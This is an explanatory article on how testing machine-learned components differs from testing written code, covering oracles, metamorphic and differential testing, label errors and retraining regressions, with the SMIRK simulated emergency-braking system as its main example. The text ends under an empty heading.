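# Testing machine-learned software: how it differs from testing written software, and the part played by controllability and observability

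## Written software, learned software and what a test does

Software testing is any activity that looks for differences between what a program does and what it should do. Most testing methods were developed when people wrote every rule that a program followed. In machine learning, a training process instead fits a mathematical function to examples, and the fitted function goes into the product. A modern car can contain both kinds of software, sometimes within a single safety function.

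Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is such a function. The brake control is code that engineers wrote from requirements. It calculates from radar readings how soon the car will hit the object ahead, and it commands the brakes. The pedestrian detector is a neural network that a training process fitted to labelled camera images. It outputs whether and where an image contains a person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system of this kind, called SMIRK. It is a useful example because its makers released its code, its data and the argument for its safety, so anyone can inspect every part. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

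### From a requirement to a working part

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team could turn "imminent" into a formula, but they had to gather images to specify "pedestrian".

A collision counts as imminent in SMIRK when the car would hit the object in less than four seconds, assuming that both keep their present course and speed. The team took the four seconds from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. In the design, Radar Logic calculates the time to collision and Brake Manager sends the brake signal. Programmers wrote both components in Python. In the simplest case, the time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, t = d / v. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, the car is 3.6 seconds from a person standing 70 metres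 ahead, so the code should raise the alarm, and 4.6 seconds from a person at 90 metres, so it should not. A reader who compares the code with the requirement can find the reason for each line.

Nobody knows how to write rules about pixel values that pick out people in any clothes, at any angle and distance. So the team scripted 4,928 short scenes in the simulator, in which eight different human figures cross the road or walk along it, and recorded camera images at ten frames per second. Each image needs a label, which is the right answer for that example. Here it is a rectangle around the pedestrian, called a bounding box. The simulator stores the exact outline of each figure, so a script could compute the boxes. For real photographs, people usually draw them by hand.

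The images and labels then shape a neural network, which is one very large formula assembled from small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, each later layer takes in activations from earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output. For the detector, the output is a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, usually written θ.

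Training is the search for good parameters. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how far the network's output for an image xᵢ lies from its label yᵢ, and the average over all N training images is the quantity to bring down:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An optimiser lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in those directions (θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size). Each step commonly uses a small batch of images. When the developers are satisfied, they stop training and the parameters stay fixed. The car gets a file of these numbers and some general-purpose code to run them.

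Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, say that developers build ordinary code deductively, whereas machine-learning systems arise inductively. Deduction applies a general rule to a particular case, as when the four-second rule determines what should happen at 70 metres. Induction derives a general rule from particular cases, and that rule can be wrong because some of the cases were wrong, or even when all of them were right. A fault in the detector may therefore be in the training data, even if every line of code is correct.

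### Where the two kinds part ways

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) sets out the contrast in a short table, given here in slightly plainer words. Its term "conventional embedded system" means software built into a device, such as brake control.

| | Conventional embedded system | ML-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Relation of output to input | Deterministic and controlled | Statistical inference |
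| Source of the behaviour | Deduction from rules | Inductive learning from training data |
| Developers' work | Writing instructions, for instance in C or Matlab | Configuring a network and choosing its hyperparameters |
| Response to a bug | A controlled fix, for every bug that testers find | Hardly any fix possible; train again |
| Requirements | Extensive and detailed | Poor, because the field of use is open |

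Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size η. They and the network's layout contain very little that is specific to pedestrians. SMIRK's detector uses YOLOv5, a ready-made network design for finding objects in images, and much the same code trained on other pictures would find traffic cones. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, describes a model's code as generic, fairly simple and less prone to error than classical software. It identifies the parameters as a major source of failures and says they are nearly impossible to test systematically.

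The row on bugs matters most in daily work. Suppose a programmer forgot to convert kilometres per hour in Radar Logic. A test at 70 metres and 70 km/h gives 1.0 seconds instead of 3.6, so the programmer finds the line, corrects it and runs the test again. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, asks what a developer can do when a network that sorts pictures of dogs and cats labels a cat as a dog. The error comes from a great many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows, so the developer has no faulty line to correct. The developer can add images and train again, but retraining can change every parameter, which makes a retrained detector close to a new product for the tester. ETSI also warns that improving a model in one respect may make it worse in another.

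Two of the rows overstate the contrast. A network with fixed parameters just does arithmetic, so the same image normally gives the same boxes. ETSI accepts that developers can make many learned systems behave deterministically. Marijan and Gotlieb treat changing outputs for identical inputs as intrinsic to machine learning, which is true of systems that keep learning in service but not of a detector with fixed parameters. The guarantee that makers can give for such a detector is still statistical, because it covers a share of images and not each one.

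"Poor requirements" is also too harsh for SMIRK. Its detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres, and locate them to within 50 centimetres. The team also limited the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, to a rural road on a clear day with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Wiesbrock and Großmann have open road scenes in mind, where nobody can list the conditions. Yet even SMIRK's figures are mostly rates and tolerances, and they don't specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, whereas a written specification for brake control has no such gap.

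### The parts of a test

A test of Radar Logic has four parts. The tester sets the conditions (an object at 70 metres, a closing speed of 70 km/h), runs the component, observes the output, and compares it with an expected result (3.6 seconds and an alarm). Marijan and Gotlieb similarly describe a test case as specific inputs together with expected outputs. The oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right, such as a number worked out by hand, a second program or a human judge. ETSI calls this procedure dynamic testing, because the system runs. Static testing covers reviewing documents and analysing code or data without running the system, and monitoring continues the observation after the product enters service.

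Testing the detector involves the same four parts. In the simulator, a tester can set the image indirectly by choosing the figure, its speed, its angle to the road and its distance. The tester would have far less control on a real road. Engineers use "controllability" to mean how easy or hard it is to bring about a chosen condition. Running the network is trivial, and observing its boxes and scores is easy too. Seeing what happened inside the network, which is a matter of observability, is harder. The comparison requires a correct label for every test image, and labels cost money or depend on a simulator.

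A single test result also supports a weaker conclusion about the learned part than about the written part. Testers can't try every speed at which a car might brake, so they divide the speeds into ranges. Wiesbrock and Großmann use 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h as an example. Testers then assume that every speed within a range gives the same test result, so a test at 35 km/h also covers 72 km/h. This assumption is reasonable for written code, and a tester can check it by reading the code to see whether the same lines run at both speeds. In a learned component, images of a pedestrian at 40 metres and at 41 pass through the same layers but produce different activations everywhere, and no line of code guarantees the same test result. For learned components, Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore assume only that the probability of failure is the same throughout a range.

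### What there is to test

With brake control, the main things to test are the requirements, the code and the finished system. Training adds more, since anything that shaped the parameters can have spoiled them. ETSI lists five kinds of test item, by which it means any piece of work that testers examine, and SMIRK has examples of all five:

- Specifications, requirements and plans, which people test by reviewing them. SMIRK's team held a formal inspection of its requirements and came out of it with two new ones, that the detector must work whatever a pedestrian's size and appearance.
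- Data, including labels. SMIRK's rules demand that each box contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest possible box. A short program can check that.
- The training infrastructure, meaning the code that prepares images, computes the loss, adjusts the parameters and keeps records.
- The model, which testers run on images that played no part in training and score with statistical measures.
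- The integrated system, from camera and radar through to the brakes.

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, divides the middle of this list differently. It separates the data, the learning program that the developers wrote, and the framework, which is the library of ready-made routines that the program uses. It argues for testing each alone because low accuracy typically results from several components together, and errors can grow or cancel out as they pass from one component to the next. If a labelling script shifted every box slightly to the left, the training code could work perfectly and still produce a detector that places pedestrians slightly to the left.

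A test level is a stage of assembly, as distinct from a test item. Borg and colleagues use six levels: data set, model, unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. Unit tests exercise one component alone, integration tests check components together, system tests check the whole product, and acceptance tests check whether users find it fit for use. These four levels existed before machine learning, and the data set and model levels were added for it. Most research on testing learned driving functions has stayed at the model level, using collections of still images. Borg and colleagues also tested braking in simulation, because many safety violations do not show up when the model is tested alone. Conversely, some model errors may do no harm, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame but finds the same person a tenth of a second later.

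Much of any learned system is still ordinary code. Of the seven software components in SMIRK's design, five are Python programs and two are trained networks, the detector and a second network that flags images unlike the training data. One of the Python programs, the Rule Engine, applies common-sense checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and a tester can treat it like any other program. ETSI labels the tests for the components of the training pipeline, and for the integration of the finished system, "classical software testing".

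The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took the same approach in November 2025 with *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), which applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. The final draft, which they put to a vote that summer, keeps the common test types and adds specialist ones for data quality and for models.

The old methods carry over best to components that do not interact with the model. ETSI finds the dependencies near the model more complex and harder to define than those in classical software. Suppose the code in the car shrinks camera images by a slightly different method from the code used in training. Each piece may pass its own unit tests, and the detector may still do badly because it receives images of a kind it never had in training. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life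 cycle, says that a system with correct code can still fail quality checks because its data violate expectations or its model has degraded. It proposes a series of automatic gates that block a release when, for example, accuracy on held-back data drops below a threshold.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Software engineers and machine-learning developers use the words "validation" and "test" differently. In engineering, verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. SMIRK's Brake Manager could pass verification by sending the signal its specification requires, but the car could still fail validation if the specified braking came too late to help.

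In machine learning, training, validation and test data are portions of a data set. The optimiser works on the training data. Developers use the validation data to compare settings and candidate models, and especially to catch overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. They hold back the test data until training is over, then use them to estimate how well the model will do on new examples. Usage varies even within the field. Zhang and colleagues reserve validation data for tuning but define test data as the data used to "validate" the model's behaviour, while Wiesbrock and Großmann describe a validation set used to assess the trained system. Marijan and Gotlieb attribute the confusion to two research communities using "testing" differently. Machine-learning researchers mean estimating a model's accuracy while they build it, whereas software testers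 mean examining the behaviour of a whole system, including its reliability and how its parts interact.

SMIRK's team avoided the worst of this problem by naming three data sets after their users. The people who build the model use the development data, which include both training and validation images, and run their own checks on the internal test data. An independent test activity uses the verification data once the model is ready for release. The team also chose different human figures for training and verification, so that the detector could not score well by memorising them. It trained on two men and a woman, and the verification images show a different woman, a child and a construction worker.

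That is stricter than the common practice of splitting one pool of images at random, but it is still not validation in the engineer's sense. Wiesbrock and Großmann point out that a final check on data split off from the training set cannot reveal that the whole collection was unbalanced or too small. All of SMIRK's images came from one simulator, whose catalogue contains no girls and no female road workers. A pass on the verification data supports a claim about simulated figures in clear daylight, but no part of the data set can show whether the car would stop for people on an actual country road.

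## Specification and expected results

"Specification" can refer to several things, and SMIRK's pedestrian detector lacks only one of them. Unlike the brake control, it has no formula to check its outputs against. People often conclude from this that learned components have no specification, which is an overstatement.

- The purpose is what the system is for. SMIRK should keep the car from hitting pedestrians, without braking for no reason.
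- A requirement on overall performance sets how well a component must do across many inputs. The 93% accuracy that SMIRK's detector must reach is one such requirement.
- A rule for each input gives the right output for anything the component may receive. The four-second rule does this for the braking decision, and nobody has written a counterpart for the detector.

Strictly defined, a specification states, independently of the implementation, what the system must do for each input it may receive. Only the rule for each input meets this definition.

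A tester can check the performance requirement without it. To find out whether the detector reaches 93%, the tester needs the right answer for every image in the test set, which people or a simulator can supply. The result applies to the road only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture there.

### The open-context argument

The open-context argument holds that nobody can fully establish such a resemblance. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, set it out for automated vehicles and other machines that work in public places. All four authors worked at Bosch, the car-parts maker. Their reasoning has five steps:

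1. The surroundings are open. A public road has endlessly many features, these can interact in endlessly many ways, and new ones appear after the product is on sale.
2. People leave some of their expectations unspoken. They can often judge the right behaviour in a situation that someone puts in front of them, but they can't list all the situations in advance. So they write general statements, which other people may read differently. Poddey and colleagues separate the "intended" purpose, which someone has written down, from the "aimed" purpose, which is what people actually meant.
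3. Nobody can describe the surroundings first and the system afterwards, because each description depends on the other. Metal structures matter to a radar, for instance, while heat radiation may not matter at all until someone fits a heat sensor.
4. Developers therefore work from a simplified model of the surroundings, the purpose and the system. Every simplification rests on assumptions, and nobody notices some of them.
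5. If an assumption is false, a product can match its written specification exactly and still be unsafe. Testers usually derive their tests from the same simplified model, so the tests pass and seem to confirm it. Poddey and colleagues consider this worse than having too little evidence.

ETSI applies the argument to machine learning. Without a full description of the software's purpose and context, testers lack an objective basis for their tests. Developers pick training examples by a "best guess", and nobody can define what a complete or representative data set would contain.

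The first step is weaker than it looks, because a rule can be complete even when the possible inputs are endless. For example, t = d / v covers every distance and every closing speed. But nobody knows a short rule for telling pedestrians from everything else, so the argument depends mostly on the second step. People recognise a pedestrian when they see one but can't state exactly what they go by.

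Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had difficulty with the word "pedestrian" when they rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of street images. KITTI has separate classes for cyclists and seated people, so the label depends on what a person is doing. The researchers tried asking eleven people "Is the object a pedestrian?" They also tried two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, with eleven answers to each. They then multiplied the share of people who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking. If those shares are 10/11 and 6/11, the object is a pedestrian with a probability of 10/11 × 6/11, or about 0.5. The two-question version gave less uncertain results, though part of that improvement must come from having 22 answers instead of eleven.

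KITTI's distinction between pedestrians and sitting people doesn't matter for a braking system, which has to brake for a person sitting in the road as much as for one walking across it. A team that trained a detector on the pedestrian class alone could add thousands of images of walkers and still have left out sitting people. Poddey and colleagues argue more generally that later steps of development can't bring back a case that an earlier step left out. Here, the team has to return to the definition of the class.

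### Labels as a partial specification

Labelled images could count as a specification, because each pairs an input with its correct output, and people or a simulator produced the pair independently of the network. A large enough set would then, in principle, give the detector a complete specification by example.

This is correct for the examples in the set, but the set has no entry for any other image and has the same gaps as the sample. For example, no test on SMIRK's images can reveal that the simulator's catalogue has no girls.

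Written rules also have gaps. Poddey and colleagues regard the gap between model and reality as comparable whether developers deduce a model or derive it from observations. The four-second threshold, for example, may be too short on an icy road. But a reader can work out what the car would do on ice under the four-second rule and object before anyone builds it. A reader can't do this with a set of labels from dry roads, because it contains no rule to apply to ice.

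### A learned component with a known answer, and a written program without one

So far the missing rule and the method of construction have gone together. They can come apart, and two well-known cases show how.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers built a mathematical model of encounters between two aircraft and used it to compute a table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds and a few other quantities, the table holds a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The table took up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores in a few megabytes. Although the networks are learned, the table already held the right output for each entry before they were trained, so a tester can compare the networks with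 it entry by entry.

The networks also allow formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron applies the function g(z) = max(0, z), so it either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which of the two happens at each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Reluplex avoided checking most of them by splitting into cases only when it had to.

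To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds throughout the range of inputs, including at points between table entries. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another was that, when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

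Such proofs cover only the network and the stated properties. The table came from a simplified model of how aircraft move, so the gap that Poddey and colleagues describe still exists at that earlier stage.

Written software can also lack a usable oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct, and this problem is older than modern machine learning. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker published *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, about programs for which either no oracle exists or one exists in theory but is too laborious to use. Some of these programs are written because nobody knows the answer, such as one that calculates the airflow around a new wing. Others produce more output than anyone could check. Weyuker's advice included trying simple inputs with known answers, judging whether results are plausible, and comparing the program with a second one written independently.

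| | Right output for each input known | No practical way to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Written software | Brake control | Weyuker's non-testable programs |
| Learned component | ACAS Xu networks | Pedestrian detector |

Whether a tester has an expected result thus depends on the task. Learned components often fall in the right-hand column because, as ETSI notes, people usually turn to machine learning for problems they can't solve efficiently by ordinary programming, including those too large or complex to specify completely.

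The method of construction still makes a difference. A reviewer who doesn't know the airflow around the wing can compare each line of the program with the equation it implements. A reviewer can't do this for an ACAS Xu network, even with the whole table at hand, because no single parameter corresponds to any part of the table. Testers also usually check learned components against examples from the same source as the training data, so an error in that source can get past both developers and testers.

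### Human labels as oracles

The most common substitute for the missing rule is a label for each test image. A short program compares the detector's boxes with those in the labels. For each pair of boxes, it divides the area they share by the total area they cover, a ratio called the intersection over union. Testers commonly accept a pair as a match if the ratio is 0.5 or more. A labelled box without a match counts as a missed pedestrian, and a detected box without a match counts as a false alarm.

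The procedure treats the labels as correct, but they are often wrong. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2025 that at least 18% of pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or badly placed. The exact share depends heavily on how much overlap and annotator agreement one requires. Even the best programs for finding label errors missed up to 66% of them.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covered all the main object classes in four data sets. Experts went through hundreds of images from each and counted the visible objects without a label. The original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another street collection. The KITTI figure is inflated because it includes regions that the makers had deliberately marked "don't care". Under a stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels high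 on which annotators largely agreed, the missing labels were 2.4% of KITTI's original total and 3.6% of Cityscapes'. Most of the omissions were small, partly hidden or crowded objects. Careful relabelling, with at least eleven judgements per object, still missed 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

Missing labels can hide a fault or make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test set shows 100 pedestrians and the annotators marked 90 of them. A detector that finds all 100 is scored as having ten false alarms, while a detector that misses the same ten people as the annotators gets a perfect score. Distant, half-hidden people are hard for both annotators and detectors to spot, so both are likely to miss the same people.

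The 2026 study also found that better labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a detector reaches a fixed figure such as 93%.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester without labels can also check how outputs relate to each other. A metamorphic relation is a rule about what should happen to the output when the input changes in a known way. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced testing with such relations in 1998, for written software. For example, a tester who doesn't know the shortest route from A to B on a large map can still check that the program finds a route of the same length from B to A, provided there are no one-way streets.

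When a street image is mirrored, the pedestrian detector must detect the same pedestrian at the mirrored position. In an image 640 pixels wide, mirroring moves a point at horizontal position x to 640 − x, so a box from x₁ to x₂ should become a box from 640 − x₂ to 640 − x₁, with its vertical position unchanged.

Suppose a detector was trained on labels that a faulty script had shifted five pixels to the left. In an image 640 pixels wide, a person stands between pixels 100 and 160, and the detector puts the box at 95 to 155. The tester doesn't know where the person is, but can calculate from this box that the one in the mirrored image should run from 485 to 545. The person in the mirrored image is at 480 to 540, and the detector, with the same shift, reports 475 to 535. The expected and reported boxes share 50 pixels of width and together cover 70, so if their heights are equal, the intersection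 over union is 50/70, or 0.71. The test reveals the fault without any labels if the tester requires at least 0.9, but not if the tester accepts the usual 0.5.

This test cannot detect any error that mirroring preserves. If the script had shifted the boxes upwards instead, the two outputs would match. They would also match if the detector missed the same person in both images. Developers often add mirrored copies to the training images, which helps a detector satisfy the relation whether or not it finds more people. When the relation fails, the tester learns that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which.

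Someone also has to check that the relation is true. Mirroring an image should not affect whether a component detects a pedestrian, but a component that reads road signs should change its answer when mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign.

Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, treats such relations as partial specifications. He describes them as k-safety properties, where k is the number of runs the tester must compare. The mirror test has k = 2. His specification language, NOMOS, lets a tester write these relations down, then generates inputs that break them. It works for images, speech recognition and sentiment analysis, among other tasks. He also used it to test 38 properties of models that translate programs between programming languages. One was that renaming a function's parameter should not change how many parameters the translated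 function has.

Enişer also used relations to decide what counts as a failure in learned driving and robot control. Traffic in a simulator can make a crash unavoidable, so a crash alone doesn't show that the system failed. His tool π-fuzz compares related situations. If the system copes with one situation but crashes in an easier version, the crash was avoidable. By the same logic, a car that stops in time for a person standing in the road at 60 km/h should also stop in time from the same distance at 50 km/h.

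### Differential testing

Weyuker's suggestion of a second program is now called differential testing. The tester gives the same input to two or more systems that should do the same job and looks for disagreements. For the pedestrian detector, this means training a second detector separately, running both on unlabelled images, and matching their boxes. Where one reports a person and the other doesn't, at least one is wrong, and a human checks the image to see which. People judge only the disputed images, so the method suits large collections of raw recordings. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, automated the search for images on which several networks disagree.

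The method misses every error that the systems share. Suppose that two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, and nearly every miss would show up as a disagreement. If both learned from the same images, with the same omissions, they might miss exactly the same 5%, and the test would reveal none of these misses. Real pairs presumably fall between these extremes, and the tester can't tell where without labels. If the fault is in the data, using different training data helps more than using a different network design.

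### Checks on stated properties

Some requirements apply to any single output, whatever the right answer is. A box must lie inside the image, and a confidence score must be between 0 and 1. Other checks use physics, such as the rule that a person's real height is roughly the height of the box in pixels, times the distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 300 pixels high at a radar distance of 40 metres would contain a person 12 metres tall, so something is wrong. SMIRK's Rule Engine makes such checks while the system runs.

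Property checks are also useful for systems whose output varies between runs, such as agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions. Since a tester can't expect one exact text from an agent, the test can instead require a property to hold in every run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes property-based and metamorphic testing as useful foundations for such systems, but finds that there is still no comprehensive framework.

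A proof of the ACAS Xu kind is the strongest form of property check, but it needs a property that can be expressed in terms of the inputs. "Another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of distance and angle, but "the image contains a pedestrian" does not translate into ranges of pixel values. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels also has 921,600 inputs, whereas ACAS Xu has five. For the detector, verifiers can at most hope to prove a local property, such as that slight changes in the brightness of one particular image do not change the output. They would still need a label for that image to know whether the output is correct.

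Property checks miss any error that yields a plausible output. A detector that never reports anyone passes every check described here, passes the mirror test, and gives the same output as any other detector that never reports anyone. Only an oracle that gives the people's actual locations, such as a set of labels, will reveal the fault. The methods without labels are therefore best suited to extending a test beyond the labelled images, once labels have shown that the detector basically works.

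### What projects have tested in practice

*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed look at the tests in open-source machine-learning projects, though it is now several years old. The researchers took the 500 most-starred of 29,972 GitHub repositories and discarded 362, mainly toolkits, documentation and projects without an identifiable model. Of the remaining 138, they kept 11 whose tests were in Python or C/C++, including Apollo, a self-driving platform with 28 models, and the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. Six people then read a random sample of 1,588 test cases and sorted them by testing strategy.

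Of the tests, 24.5% checked errors and exceptions, such as whether the program rejects data of the wrong type. Tests that accepted a result within a tolerance instead of requiring an exact value made up 17.1%, and all 11 projects had at least one. These shares overlap because one test can use several strategies.

A typical tolerance test passes if |r − e| < a + b·|e|, where r is the result, e is the expected value, and a and b are small numbers that the developer chooses. With e = 3.6 seconds and a = b = 0.01, the result must be within 0.046 seconds of e, so 3.63 passes and 3.70 fails. The tolerance allows for rounding and for random variation between training runs, but the developer still needs an oracle to supply e.

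The 15 strategies that Openja and colleagues list include neither metamorphic nor differential testing. The researchers may have put some examples under other headings, since they relied heavily on the form of each check. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a later review of tests for models that process program code, also found that industry had made little use of metamorphic testing. The eleven popular projects that Openja and colleagues studied can't represent the whole field, and ordinary projects probably tested less, since the selection excluded any project with fewer than five test files. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), 68% of the open-source deep-learning projects studied had no unit tests.

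Newer studies concentrate on agents. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 137 of them. Half had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack. Only eight had tests specifically for prompt injection or similar attacks, in which text from a web page or file steers the model away from what the user wants. The difference from the 68% figure doesn't prove that practice has improved, because Dai and colleagues chose fairly popular projects of one type. They also recorded only whether tests existed, not how well they worked.

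In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly ten widely used agents test the ordinary code that depends on a language model's output, such as code that reads a reply and decides which tool to run. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code, ranging from 5% to 93% across projects. The researchers also inserted small artificial faults, and the tests caught 34% of them on average. Many of the missed faults must have been in lines that no test ran, since a test can't catch a fault in code it never reaches. The tests were generally more thorough where the code expects a stated format or a short list of permitted values than where the model's output is open-ended, as when one agent coordinates the work of others.

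## Failures, faults and how many tests are enough

A failure is a deviation from the result or service people expect of a system, and a fault is a flaw that can cause a failure. In Radar Logic, a forgotten unit conversion is a fault, and the wrong time to collision it produces is a failure. ETSI mentions faults that never cause a failure because of the way people use the product, or because another part of the program corrects the result.

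One failed test of Radar Logic is strong evidence of a fault, if the expected result was right and the test equipment worked. Correcting the faulty line also helps at distances nobody tested, because the same line runs for all of them.

A wrong output from the detector doesn't lead to any such line, and the requirements may even allow it. SMIRK's detector is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so it can miss 70 out of 1,000 in a test and still pass. ETSI calls such an error rate "natural", says people should accept it within statistical limits, and doesn't treat a single failed test as a sign of a fault. Wiesbrock suggests that people may well be satisfied with one misclassification in 10,000 cases.

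### When a single error is too many

Someone responsible for safety can object that a pedestrian hit by the car is not helped by the 999 others it would have avoided. The definition of a failure supports this objection, because people expect an emergency brake to stop the car for a person in the road. If the car doesn't brake, the system has failed, even if the detector's requirement allows some misses.

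The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the accepted error rate applies to one component's outputs, while the danger arises in the whole system. ETSI notes that an isolated misclassification may have a negligible effect or make the entire system fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a car approaching a stopped car. The detector passes its results to a tracker, a program that remembers objects from one frame to the next. A single missed detection is harmless in this case, but the tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

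When the detector misses an object in one frame, the cause will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, because successive frames show the same object in the same light and from nearly the same angle. Nine misses in a row are therefore far more likely than they would be if every frame had an independent 7% chance of a miss, which would make the probability 0.07⁹, or about 4 in 100 billion. Testers need to know how the misses cluster as well as how many there are.

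A dangerous error is worth investigating even when the overall error rate is within its limit, because the detector may fail on a large group of similar images. ETSI says that nobody has yet defined well enough which statistical deviations count as individual failures, so each team has to decide before testing which errors it won't tolerate even once.

### Faults in the data

In *The AIQ Meta-Testbed*, Borg (2020) argued that "bug" is the wrong word for a misclassification because it suggests a defect in source code. He proposed "snag" for any difference between the existing and required behaviour of software that combines code and data. An ordinary bug in the training code or the infrastructure around it can cause a snag, but the cause is often inadequate training data, which Borg called a "dug". Zhang and colleagues kept the word "bug" and widened its meaning to include imperfections in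 data.

A training set without any seated people contains a dug. A labelling script that shifts every box to the left has a bug, which produces a dug in the labels. Repairing the detector then requires correcting the script, recomputing the labels and training the detector again, because it keeps its old parameters until it is retrained. Some snags may have no repairable cause. If a wall hides all of a person except one shoe, the image may contain too little information for any detector to find them.

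### Retraining as repair

Developers usually repair a model by adding or correcting training examples and retraining it, but this can break what worked before. Suppose a detector finds 930 of 1,000 test pedestrians, and finds 940 after retraining. The new version may have found ten more people and lost none, or found 40 more and lost 30. Researchers call each loss a negative flip, meaning a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips, which is 3% in the second example.

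Negative flips occur even when nobody changes the data or the design. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks with the same design and training images, which differed only in their random starting parameters. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet their results differed on 10.4%. If half of these differences were images that only the first network classified correctly, replacing it with the second would break about 5.2% of the cases. Training had found two sets of parameters with the same average loss, and the loss function did not favour making the same mistakes as before.

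The problem grows when an update adds classes. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary retraining with additional classes gave a negative flip rate of 14.0% on CIFAR100 and 9.2% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. They suggest that each new class narrows the margins between the existing ones, so a slight shift in a boundary changes more answers. A team that added a class for seated people to its pedestrian detector would risk new errors on people the detector already recognised.

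Developers can reduce the losses by using the old model to train the new one. Yan and colleagues added a term to the loss function that penalises the new network for differing from the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. In one experiment this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. Ricci and colleagues lowered their rates to 9.3% and 6.0% with a related method.

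Another approach is to change only the weights that seem responsible for a failure. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried this at Fujitsu on a network that sorts car images into seven classes. Their program looked for weights that strongly influenced the failed cases but not the successful ones, then searched for better values for them. They tried 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. For cars seen from the front or back, they found repairs that caused no new errors, though the gain was small. For partly hidden cars, they could preserve overall accuracy but not every correct classification. When they allowed no losses in either the training or the test data, the program repaired very few images, sometimes one or none.

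*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image-classification tasks. Methods that retrained the whole model raised its accuracy by an average of 0.17% relative to the starting value. Methods that altered particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that altered particular neurons lowered it by 1.01%. The methods corrected some wrong outputs but generally worked less well on larger models. No method combined the best repairs with better accuracy while preserving fairness, resistance to small disturbances and answers that were already correct.

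Retraining also uses up test data. Once developers train a detector on the images it failed, its success on those images is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. You et al. found that some earlier studies had repaired a model with part of the test set, which can make a repair look better than it is. Checking a repair properly requires new images of the same kind and a complete rerun of the old tests.

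### How many tests without a failure

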